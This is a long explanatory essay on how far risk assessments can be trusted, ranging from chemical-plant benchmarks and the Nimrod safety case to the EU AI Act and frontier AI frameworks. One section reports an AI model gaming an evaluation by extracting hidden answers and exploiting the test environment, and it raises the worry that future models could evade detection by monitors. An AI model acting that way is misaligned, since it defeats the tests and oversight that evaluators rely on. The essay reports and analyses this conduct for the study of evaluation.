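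A new rule might not change much at first. Ersdal expects that operators would probably keep defining and using criteria much as they do now, whichever option the authorities chose. If the authorities wanted something different, he thinks they would have to give practical examples of it.

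## How far risk assessments can be trusted with and without a threshold

In Norway, weak limits turned many risk analyses into "trivial" verification. Critics of risk assessment often complain, more seriously, that the assessor knew the desired answer in advance. Some of them think a threshold helps, because without one an assessor can call any result acceptable. Others think a threshold tempts the assessor to produce a number just below it.

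Both can be true, and the damage depends on how much honest assessors would disagree about the same plant. An assessor who wanted a different figure would have to invent it if honest assessors would nearly agree, but if their figures would differ a hundredfold, the assessor could reach the desired figure through choices that other experts would also defend.

### How an assessor can reach the wanted answer

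*Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* (Gadd, Keeley and Balmforth, 2003), a study for HSE (research report RR151), lists common mistakes, including carrying out an assessment to justify a decision that somebody has already made. Suppose the owner of the mixing room decides not to buy the extraction system, then hires a consultant to assess the room. If the law contains no threshold, the consultant can report the risk of 1 in 20,000 accurately and call it "low".

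RR151 also warns against "salami slicing", in which a company divides hazardous work among more people so that the risk to each looks small. If 100 people shared the 20 posts in the mixing room, each would spend a fifth of the time there and face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 20,000. The expected number of deaths would still be one per thousand years. This trick is most useful when a company must meet a limit on individual risk, so it supports the second claim. Reverse ALARP, another item on the list, works without one.

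RR151 is a collection of pitfalls, not a survey, so it can't show which kind of abuse is more common. The thousandfold differences between American cancer standards show how much freedom vague wording gives officials, but not that the officials wanted a particular result.

Comparing the two claims directly would require giving similar teams the same plant to analyse, telling only some of them the limit, and giving some of them a reason to want the plant to pass. In the European benchmark exercises, which had a different purpose, several teams analysed the same plant with no permit at stake, so the results show how much assessments vary even when nobody has an obvious reason to favour one answer.

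### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results of the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001 with EU funding. Seven teams, including HSE's major hazards unit and research institutes from France, the Netherlands and Finland, analysed a real ammonia store that feeds a fertiliser plant. The store has a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and road tankers. The teams received the same documents, could visit the site once, and shared the answers to their questions.

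Each team first identified the hazards and then calculated the risks with its own methods. The teams also agreed to analyse eleven reference accidents from one team's list. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, and the seventh counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause it. The table shows some of the differences, with the ratios rounded.

| What the teams estimated | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
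|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly frequency of a 10-inch pipe rupturing, first attempt | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 |
| The same pipe, after the teams agreed on basic assumptions | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 217,000 | 6 |
| Distance at which ammonia from a burst pressurised tank could kill 1% of people | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
| The same distance for a burst ship's tank | 65 m | 10,000 m | 154 |
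| Average radius of the area where individual risk exceeds 1 in 100,000 per year | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
| The same radius for 1 in 1,000,000 per year | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2 |

Much of the initial disagreement about the pipe came from teams answering different questions. One team considered 10 metres of pipe, and others considered 900. Some assumed the pipe was in use all year, and one assumed it was in use for 20 hours. Once all teams used the same length and hours of use, their estimates came much closer together.

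This didn't work for every accident. For a road tanker breaking away from its loading arm, the highest estimate was still 14,000 times the lowest. One team had divided the accident into four possible causes, such as the truck moving off too early or a badly connected flange, but published failure data covered only one of them. The team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Its analysis was arguably more thorough, since trucks do move off too early, but it also depended most on judgement.

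Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as mostly a factor of 10 to 100, with the arm that unloads ships as the exception. Their figures show a factor of about 600 for that arm, but an even larger one, about 3,100, for a road tanker bursting. The median across the eleven reference accidents was 44.

The estimates of harm varied for similar reasons. One team took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean an instant release of everything, another took it to mean a failed inner tank inside an intact concrete wall, and a third took it to mean the loss of 40% of the roof. Estimates for the ship's tank also varied because of a gap in knowledge. When liquid ammonia spills onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' figures for the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%.

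Such gaps were the exception. Lauridsen and colleagues think the physics is generally well understood, and attribute much of the variation to "operational" uncertainty, meaning the choices analysts make about data, models, definitions and simplifications. Better science alone wouldn't remove this uncertainty, and a motivated assessor can exploit it because each choice looks reasonable on its own.

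All seven teams identified the most important hazardous events. The six that estimated frequencies nearly agreed on which reference accidents were most likely, and all six ranked the bursting road tanker as the least likely. The seventh team counted the barriers against each accident, which doesn't show how reliable each barrier is, so its ranking was quite different. A risk analysis may therefore be a fairly good guide to where a plant should spend its safety budget, even if the analysis gives a poor estimate of the total risk.

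More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* describes an exercise from 2021 to 2024 in which 21 teams modelled how ammonia spreads through the air, using field trials from the 1980s and 1990s. HSE (2022) reported in slides on the exercise that, for one group of models, some predictions matched the measurements well, but outliers produced an overall spread of one to two orders of magnitude in concentration. These teams could check their predictions against measurements, which is not possible for an estimate that a tank will burst once in a million years.

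### What the spread does to a pass-or-fail limit

Suppose somebody wants to build a house one kilometre from the ammonia store, and the limit on residents' risk is 1 in 1,000,000 per year. Five ASSURANCE teams gave figures that can be compared for the area where the risk exceeds this limit. If each area is treated as a circle around the store, two teams would allow the house and three would forbid it. The most cautious team would keep four times as much land free of houses as the least cautious one.

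A limit can still work when estimates disagree, if the risk is far above it. The coordinators had invented an unusually dense population around the plant to make the differences between teams visible. Under the Dutch criterion for societal risk, an accident with a yearly frequency of 1 in 100,000 may kill at most 10 people. For that frequency, the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths, so every team that made the calculation found the plant over the limit.

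A simple model, which isn't taken from ASSURANCE, shows how often the spread would lead to the wrong verdict. Let r be the true risk and L the limit. Assume that the logarithm (base 10) of an honest assessor's estimate follows a normal distribution around the logarithm of r, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 95% of estimates then fall within a factor of ten of the truth, on either side. The probability that an estimate comes out below the limit is

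P(pass) = Φ((log₁₀ L − log₁₀ r) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The third column of the table shows what happens if a company commissions five independent assessments and submits the lowest. The last shows the effect of requiring an estimate ten times below the limit, as a safety margin.

| True risk | One assessor passes the plant | Lowest of five passes it | One assessor passes it with a tenfold margin |
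|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 2% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 times the limit | 17% | 61% | 0.2% |
| A third of the limit | 83% | Over 99.9% | 15% |
| A tenth of the limit | 98% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

A plant with three times the permitted risk would usually fail with one assessor. If it could choose among five, it would pass more often than not, even though none of them had falsified anything. Real consultants share databases and software, so their errors are not independent and shopping around would help the plant less than this. But shared errors also mean that all the consultants may be wrong in the same direction.

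The margin protects the public from most of these mistakes, but it also means rejecting many plants that are safe enough. Even with five assessors to choose from, a plant at ten times the limit would fail about nine times out of ten. Without a limit, the company doesn't need to look for a low estimate, since it can call any of the five acceptable. The second claim therefore describes a weakness of thresholds, but it doesn't show that leaving them out would make assessments more honest.

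### Prescribing the calculation as well as the limit

Dutch law forbids building homes or schools where the individual risk from an industrial plant exceeds 1 in 1,000,000. Using different software could change the estimated risk and so decide whether land can be built on, which could be worth a great deal of money. The Dutch government has tried to reduce this spread between estimates.

Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002), in *Benchmark risk analysis models*, compared five sets of tools on an imaginary Dutch plant. They asked the participants to follow the official guidelines, but all of them departed from these because of their software, for practical reasons or on principle. The results still mostly agreed to within one order of magnitude, a great improvement on earlier exercises. Ale and colleagues doubted that the authorities would notice such departures, and thought that further improvement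 would be difficult unless the guidelines became law.

The government then went further, and from 2008 the law prescribed one program, SAFETI-NL, and a detailed manual. *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013) found that results had become much more uniform. Companies now submit their input files so that inspectors can repeat the calculation. Inspectors sometimes find that the files don't match the written report, which Uijt de Haag and colleagues say is often due to a copying error.

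Uniform results may be inaccurate, though users may take the agreement between them as a sign that they are right. Much of the failure data behind the method dates from the 1960s. For some installations the calculated risk changes little over hundreds of metres, so a small change in a failure frequency can move the boundary of the forbidden area a long way, and even a shift of a few metres can change the verdict.

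Prescribing the method also limits what a company can gain by making its plant safer. The failure frequencies are fixed, and a company that installs a better preventive system has to provide strong evidence before it may use a lower one. Users complained about this especially when a plant was over the limit and they had proposed safety measures to bring it under. They had some freedom to use other models, but the authorities recorded only two requests in five years. One concerned a natural gas plant, where a different model of burning jets gave a shorter flame and a smaller risk area. The smaller area gave the applicant an incentive to prefer this model, but the reviewers found it well documented and validated against more experiments than the official one, so the applicant was apparently also right about the physics. Nothing in the Dutch evaluation shows that consultants deliberately aimed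 for numbers just below the limit.

Flanders let its consultants choose their own software. *New Manual for Risk Calculations in Flanders* (Imbrechts) reports that the government found that results depended heavily on the expert and the program, and wrote a common manual in response. The differences persisted, and *Road to more uniform and more transparent results for the QRA* (Imbrechts and Gommers, 2025) compared twelve ways to reduce them. Having one organisation do every calculation would produce the most uniform results, but would make the government dependent on a single supplier. Requiring companies to alternate between experts from one permit application to the next would make it harder for them to keep returning to one whose results favour them. The study didn't recommend this because companies wanted to keep their free choice of expert.

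The Flemish government plans more shared case studies and will recalculate results with reference software as a basis for questioning the experts. Companies and consultants also asked it to apply the limits less rigidly, since a company can lose its permit for going slightly over one. The request is self-interested, but it fits the evidence, because no method in these exercises could reliably distinguish a risk just above a limit from one just below it.

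### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably touched a hot air duct. This danger had been present in the design for decades. The aircraft's recent safety case should have identified it but did not deal with it properly.

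The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and so treated the work largely as paperwork. BAE presented the work as complete with about 40% of the hazards still open. QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly.

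The project had criteria for rating hazards by likelihood and severity, and the ratings were supposed to determine what happened next. But the assumption that the aircraft was safe undermined the analysis before anyone could apply the criteria. As at Chevron's Richmond refinery, a numerical limit wouldn't have helped much, because the estimate would probably have been too low.

Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format itself encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm, early enough to change the design. She also points out that there is little evidence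 that safety cases work.

Defenders reply that the Nimrod safety case was a bad example of a useful method. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on the main hazards. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would take safety for granted. Tim Kelly, a leading advocate of the method, had already described similar abuses in *Are 'Safety Cases' Working?* (2008), including safety cases written to excuse a design that nobody wants to change. On this view, a proper safety case includes the evidence against it and gives a reviewer an explicit argument to challenge.

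The reply is reasonable, but it depends on a reviewer who attacks the argument. Nimrod had a nominally independent adviser, which made little difference. Leveson's alternative has a similar weakness, since a company can also assign too little time or too few people to a search for hazards. Her approach does at least give the analysts the right task, and if they find nothing wrong, their managers can ask how hard they looked.

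### Three answers from one AI evaluation

For the most capable AI models, assessors have even more room for judgement. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no stable scientific consensus because the technology is changing so quickly. An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much a single choice can matter even before anyone estimates a risk.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). It doesn't measure how long the model can run.

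The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work that exploited the test environment to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software set-up. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

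| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

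Suppose a developer had promised additional safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below this capability threshold under METR's standard method and exceed it under either of the other two methods. An assessor who wanted to avoid the safeguards could do so by choosing the standard method, without changing any data.

All three figures measure capability, not risk. A model that can complete a 70-hour programming task may do little harm if it has no access to important systems, while a less capable one may do a lot if someone misuses it. To estimate the risk, an assessor would also need to know who uses the model, what it can access, how well the safeguards work, and how much damage would follow, all of which add uncertainty.

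METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on expert judgement because the measurement was too uncertain to settle the question.

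### What makes a result easier to trust

Even where the law sets no threshold, an assessor can fix the criteria before the analysis, so that they can't be chosen to suit the result. The owner of the mixing room could write down a limit of 1 in 50,000 before she hires a consultant, and would then have to explain herself if she accepted 1 in 20,000. The ASSURANCE results suggest that she should also fix the definitions and main assumptions, such as what counts as an explosion and how many hours a year the room is in use. METR did this in its evaluation by applying its standard rule for cheating. It therefore didn't pick its estimate of 11.3 hours after seeing the alternatives, though the estimate could still be inaccurate.

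Stating the uncertainty helps readers judge how close a result is to the limit. If the estimate for the mixing room were anywhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 80,000, a limit of 1 in 50,000 would fall inside the range, and nobody would know whether the room passes. The assessor could then gather better data or add a margin. Dutch officials now use cautious values for failure frequencies where they can. Even so, an assessor's own range may be too narrow. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems found that the error ranges given by individual teams were much narrower than the differences between the teams.

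That is a strong argument for a second, independent assessment, but the reviewers need time, skill and the freedom to disagree. Flanders hesitated to make consultants check each other's work because there were probably too few of them, and someone would have to settle their disputes. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. It also warns the public not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

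Assessors' access to a developer's systems matters as much as their formal independence. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and METR took its detection as a good sign for OpenAI's monitoring. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that traditional testing before release cannot rule this out, and that checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

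Publication lets people outside the process find mistakes and ask why the assessor made a particular choice. METR published all three results, so readers could see how much depended on the scoring. ASSURANCE published its comparison but not the seven teams' full reports, which contained confidential material. Its results identified the teams only by number. A reader can see that team 3's estimate of how often the truck's loading arm would fail was 14,000 times team 2's, but can't look up either team's reasoning.

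## High-risk AI systems in the EU and residual risk "judged to be acceptable"

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and decides who gets an interview. In tests it wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 15% of qualified women. If employers use it on 10,000 qualified men and 10,000 qualified women a year, it will wrongly reject about 1,000 of the men and 1,500 of the women. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the company to reduce such risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't say what level of risk is acceptable or how to decide.

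The duty covers "high-risk" systems, and separate duties apply to general-purpose models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an independent safety assessment, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Breaking the rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

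### The steps in Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as of July 2026, the provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It then estimates and evaluates the risks from intended use and from foreseeable misuse, such as an employer never looking at the rejected applications. The provider also evaluates any further risks that appear in data from the system's use once it is on sale. Finally, it adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures.

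Article 9(5) requires those measures to reduce the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes this judgment. In practice it will usually be the provider, who runs the whole process and, for most listed uses, certifies its own compliance.

The Act is more specific about the order of the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", for instance by retraining the hiring tool on better data. It must then control the risks it can't eliminate, perhaps by having a person review borderline rejections, and give employers the information and training they need.

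Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. But the provider chooses them, and they apply to the system's performance, which may be a poor measure of the risk. With a limit of 15% on wrong rejections, the hiring tool would pass for both groups, even though it wrongly rejects one group more often than the other.

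Another paragraph limits the whole article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this would exempt a provider from judging the risks it can do least about. Legislators almost certainly didn't intend that, but the wording allows it.

### The model from medical devices

Makers of medical devices have worked with a similar duty for years. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for these devices, requires manufacturers to set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance. The maker of an infusion pump might decide, before analysing any particular fault, that the risk of a fatal overdose must be below one in ten million uses. The standard doesn't supply the figure, so the manufacturer can choose a lenient one, as Norwegian oil companies did.

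EU law adds that manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible". According to *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), the Commission took those words literally. In 2010 it objected to passages in ISO 14971 that treated them as similar to ALARP and so let manufacturers consider cost. The standard's 2012 European edition then ruled out economic considerations.

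The bodies that certify medical devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew when they could stop reducing risk. One piece of trade advice was to put any economic considerations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the strict rule encouraged companies to hide their cost-benefit analyses. Their evidence is a paper from the certifiers and some consultants' web pages, so it doesn't show how common the practice was.

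The current medical device regulation softens the duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" by defining the phrase to mean as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, a surgeon's electric cutting tool would burn fewer patients at lower power, but the manufacturer doesn't have to lower the power so far that the tool no longer cuts. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act reused "as far as possible" without the definition.

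### "As far as possible" against reasonableness

The argument for the strict wording is that software companies themselves decide whether a risk is acceptable. Their engineers are poorly placed to weigh a job applicant's rights against the company's costs, and the company saves money whenever it resolves a doubt in its own favour. Under a rule that ignores cost, the company can't use cost as an excuse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that this is a strong argument, and that the phrase serves as a warning to careless developers that the EU means to be strict.

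They still oppose the strict wording, because a provider can always add one more safeguard and has to stop somewhere. They expect providers to stop at the "state of the art", which for medical devices seems to mean roughly current good practice in the industry. For AI, smaller companies would probably copy the largest ones, whose practice can change for commercial reasons. In January 2023, for example, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts to keep up with OpenAI. The strict wording would then implicitly leave industry to decide how much risk is acceptable.

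Under a test of reasonableness, the provider would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and any loss of usefulness, much as courts do in negligence cases. It would have to give its reasons openly. This test can be stricter than a requirement to reduce risks as far as possible, since a system may do too little good to justify the risks that remain. Its main weakness is that people disagree about how much weight each factor deserves, and even judges find the balancing hard. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore want doubts resolved in favour of caution, and suggest ALARP, with its gross disproportion test, as a possible compromise. They also want regulators and affected groups to help decide what is acceptable.

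The European Parliament's 2023 amendments came closest to what they wanted. The table compares them with the Commission's proposal and the final Act.

| Question | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far must design reduce the risk? | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| What must be true of the residual risk? | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
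| Does the article involve outside experts and stakeholders? | No | Yes, when relevant | No |
| Does it weigh measures against the system's benefits? | No | Yes | No |

The final text adopted the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but dropped the word "reasonably" from the requirement that residual risk be "judged to be acceptable". The Council, which represents the member states' governments, introduced the limit to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce.

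Suppose the provider has retrained the hiring tool, which now wrongly rejects 9% of qualified men and 11% of qualified women. Spending another €1 million on data collection would cut the women's figure to 10%, giving 100 more qualified women an interview each year. As the Commission once read "as far as possible", the provider would have to pay and then look for the next improvement. Under a reasonableness test, it would ask whether 500 interviews over five years are worth €2,000 each. The final text supports both readings. The improvement is technically feasible, which suggests that the provider must make it, but the provider could reply that it can't "reasonably" mitigate a risk this expensive to reduce.

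### Harms without a common unit

Even if a provider is allowed to weigh costs, it needs a value for the harm of losing an interview. The owner of the mixing room could weigh the price of a detector against the risk because HSE publishes a value for preventing a death, but no authority publishes one for preventing a woman from losing an interview because of her sex. The provider could estimate her lost wages, though that would leave out much of what makes discrimination wrong.

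The draft European standard for AI risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, defines harm as injury or damage to health, or "interference" with a fundamental right. A person can suffer interference without any loss. If somebody reads her personal data without permission, that counts even if nothing else happens to her. The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. A provider can't justify interfering with an absolute right on the grounds that the loss is small or the benefit elsewhere is large.

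Protecting one right can also put another at risk. To check whether the tool treats ethnic minorities worse, the provider needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive personal data. The European Commission proposed letting providers use such data to detect and correct bias, with safeguards, in the same package of amendments that postponed the high-risk duties. Article 9(5) still requires the provider to judge the overall residual risk, which means combining discrimination, privacy and any harm to health in a single judgement.

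Acceptable risk is easier to judge for medical devices, because the patient who might suffer from a device's faults is usually the one it is meant to help, and both the harm and the benefit concern health. A hiring tool, by contrast, saves the employer time while the applicants bear most of the risk.

### What the European standard leaves to the provider

The Act relies on technical standards to detail its general requirements. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the risk management standard, prEN 18228.

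The May 2026 draft follows the approach of ISO 14971. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Separate clauses cover setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall risk. One annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and another covers the objective evidence behind the criteria.

The CEN-CENELEC draft defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Critics can therefore object if a company justifies its criteria only by its own preferences. But a company that makes hiring software has no obvious way to find out how large a gap between men and women society accepts, and many people would say zero. The draft describes consultation with stakeholders as useful for setting criteria. A provider that consulted rejected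 applicants as well as employers might get quite different answers from one that consulted employers alone.

If the final standard keeps this approach and the EU cites it for Article 9(5), a provider could be presumed to comply with that article by meeting a criterion it wrote itself. It therefore matters who writes the standard. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that standards bodies consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request for more openness about how these bodies work.

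The draft could still change. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, gives 11 September to 11 November 2026 for public comments in Germany. The Slovenian catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date, but that may slip. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that a related standard on quality management failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments after an enquiry that closed in January. In October, the quality management standard became the first AI Act standard that the EU cited, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). If the risk management draft also took about nine months from the end of its enquiry to citation, providers would have it in August 2027.

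### More time, and the same question

That would be just in time, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. According to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, the duties for listed uses such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as industrial machinery begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The standards and official guidance weren't ready, and according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*, member states were also struggling to appoint enforcers.

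The postponement didn't change the wording of Article 9. Providers have more time to audit their systems and prepare documents, but they must still make their first Article 9(5) judgements before any regulator or court has ruled on one. A provider that sets its criteria now may have to revise them when the standard appears.

A company that makes a hiring tool may also have a reason to sell it early. Before the postponement, the European Commission explained that systems already on the market when the duties began would be covered only if their providers significantly modified them, though systems used by public authorities would have a later deadline. If that exemption moves with the new dates, the company could release its tool in November 2027 and leave it largely unchanged, and private employers could keep using it without anyone having judged its residual risk under Article 9.

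### What the hiring tool's provider would have to write

The provider of a tool released after the deadline needs a written argument. The Act doesn't prescribe its form, but a serious one might contain the entries below. The figures are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Use and misuse | Ranks applications for office jobs. Some employers will reject low scorers without reading them |
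| Harm | Qualified women lose interviews because of their sex |
| Criterion, set before testing | Wrong rejections may differ by at most 3 percentage points, including statistical uncertainty |
| Reasons for the criterion | Consultation with applicants, employers and equality bodies, and a comparison with human recruiters |
| Measures | New training data, human review of borderline cases, and instructions for employers |
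| Result | 9% for men and 11% for women, or about 200 more women than men wrongly rejected per 10,000 of each |
| Measure refused | €1 million of further data collection, with the reason |
| Judgement | Why this risk, and the tool's overall risk, are acceptable, and who decided |
| Follow-up | Yearly checks on real applications, and the gap at which sales stop |

The third entry is easy to manipulate. Before retraining, 85% of qualified women and 90% of qualified men succeeded, so the women's success rate was 94% of the men's, but their error rate was 50% higher (15% compared with 10%). A provider that required only that women succeed at least 90% as often as men would have accepted the original tool without retraining it.

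The result also depends on the size of the test. With 400 qualified people in each group, a measured gap of 2 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +6, so the provider couldn't claim to meet a limit of 3 points. To do so, it would need about 7,000 people in each group. A small company may not have that much data, and would have to accept a looser limit or admit that it doesn't know whether it meets the strict one.

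The hardest entry to defend is the reason for choosing 3 points. If human recruiters treat women worse than the tool does, the comparison with them could support that limit, but it could equally suggest that both should improve. An inspector could object that the provider tested too few people or ignored a cheap improvement. But if another provider chose a limit of 10 points and justified it just as carefully, the inspector would have no figure in Article 9 to use as grounds for rejecting it. A rejected applicant could still sue the employer under equality law, and the provider's view of what is acceptable wouldn't bind the court.

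## Frontier AI law: duties to assess against the developer's own criteria

Like the maker of a hiring tool, a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has to judge whether its product's risks are acceptable without any official level to compare them with. In the EU, a developer can comply by writing its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifying them, and holding back any model that fails them. California and New York require developers to publish a framework and follow it, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028.

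### The Seoul commitments

The formula comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately mitigated them, and to explain how it had chosen those thresholds. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds. Home governments could contribute to the thresholds, but the companies set them, and no regulator could punish a company for breaking its promise.

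Legislators later made parts of this promise binding. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's law, includes the legislature's finding that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", although not all of them reported enough. These laws contain no level of acceptable risk partly because legislators adopted a procedure that companies already used, and the companies had never agreed on a common level.

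### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). According to a summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the article requires providers to test their models, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

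The article on high-risk systems at least requires someone to judge the residual risk acceptable, but Article 55 has no such requirement. A provider could therefore argue that it complies once it has reduced a risk a little, and the Commission could argue that the provider must keep reducing it as long as any risk remains.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills this gap. Independent experts drafted it in several rounds over nine months, with comments from providers and civil society. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that concerns Article 55. Under this chapter, a provider has to reduce the systemic risks from its model until they are "acceptable", whereas the duty to mitigate was otherwise open-ended.

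Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show this in another way. Meta said it wouldn't sign, but most of the relevant providers have, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. CSET describes the main incentive as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. However, adherence isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to an opening statement reproduced in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial edition by Zacherl (2025).

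### Commitment 4, step by step

Every signatory must assess four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, such as criminals using its next model to break into company networks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities". The tiers must be "measurable" and include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". The tiers are therefore capability thresholds, and estimates of the actual risk are optional. In this example, the developer builds 100 simulated company networks. A model that breaks into 20 of them reaches tier 1, and one that breaks into 50 reaches tier 2. The developer's framework must also outline the safeguards for each tier. For tier 2, the developer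 promises to supply the model only to security firms it has vetted.

The developer must then justify how using these tiers "ensures" that the risk is acceptable. It might argue that a model with fewer than 50 break-ins gives criminals little they can't get from existing tools.

CSET considers it critical that the developer defines the tiers in advance, so that it can't adjust its tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited, because the developer can change the tiers if it can justify doing so, and no fixed level stops the accepted risk from rising with each model. If the next model breaks into 60 networks, the developer needs a tier that this model hasn't reached, so it might add tier 3 at 80 and relax the safeguards for tier 2. It would have to record how and why it changed the framework, and give the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces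 these rules, within five business days.

After testing the model, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm, and may express the estimate in a word such as "moderate". The developer must then apply a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must account for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the testers failed to bring out its full abilities, and that users will find ways around the safeguards.

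The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin. Suppose the model breaks into 40 of the 100 networks. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 30% to 50%. A developer that adds ten percentage points for uncertainty would put the model in tier 2 and restrict access to it, while one that adds five would leave it in tier 1 and could sell it more widely. The margin can therefore matter as much as where tier 2 starts, and the developer chooses both.

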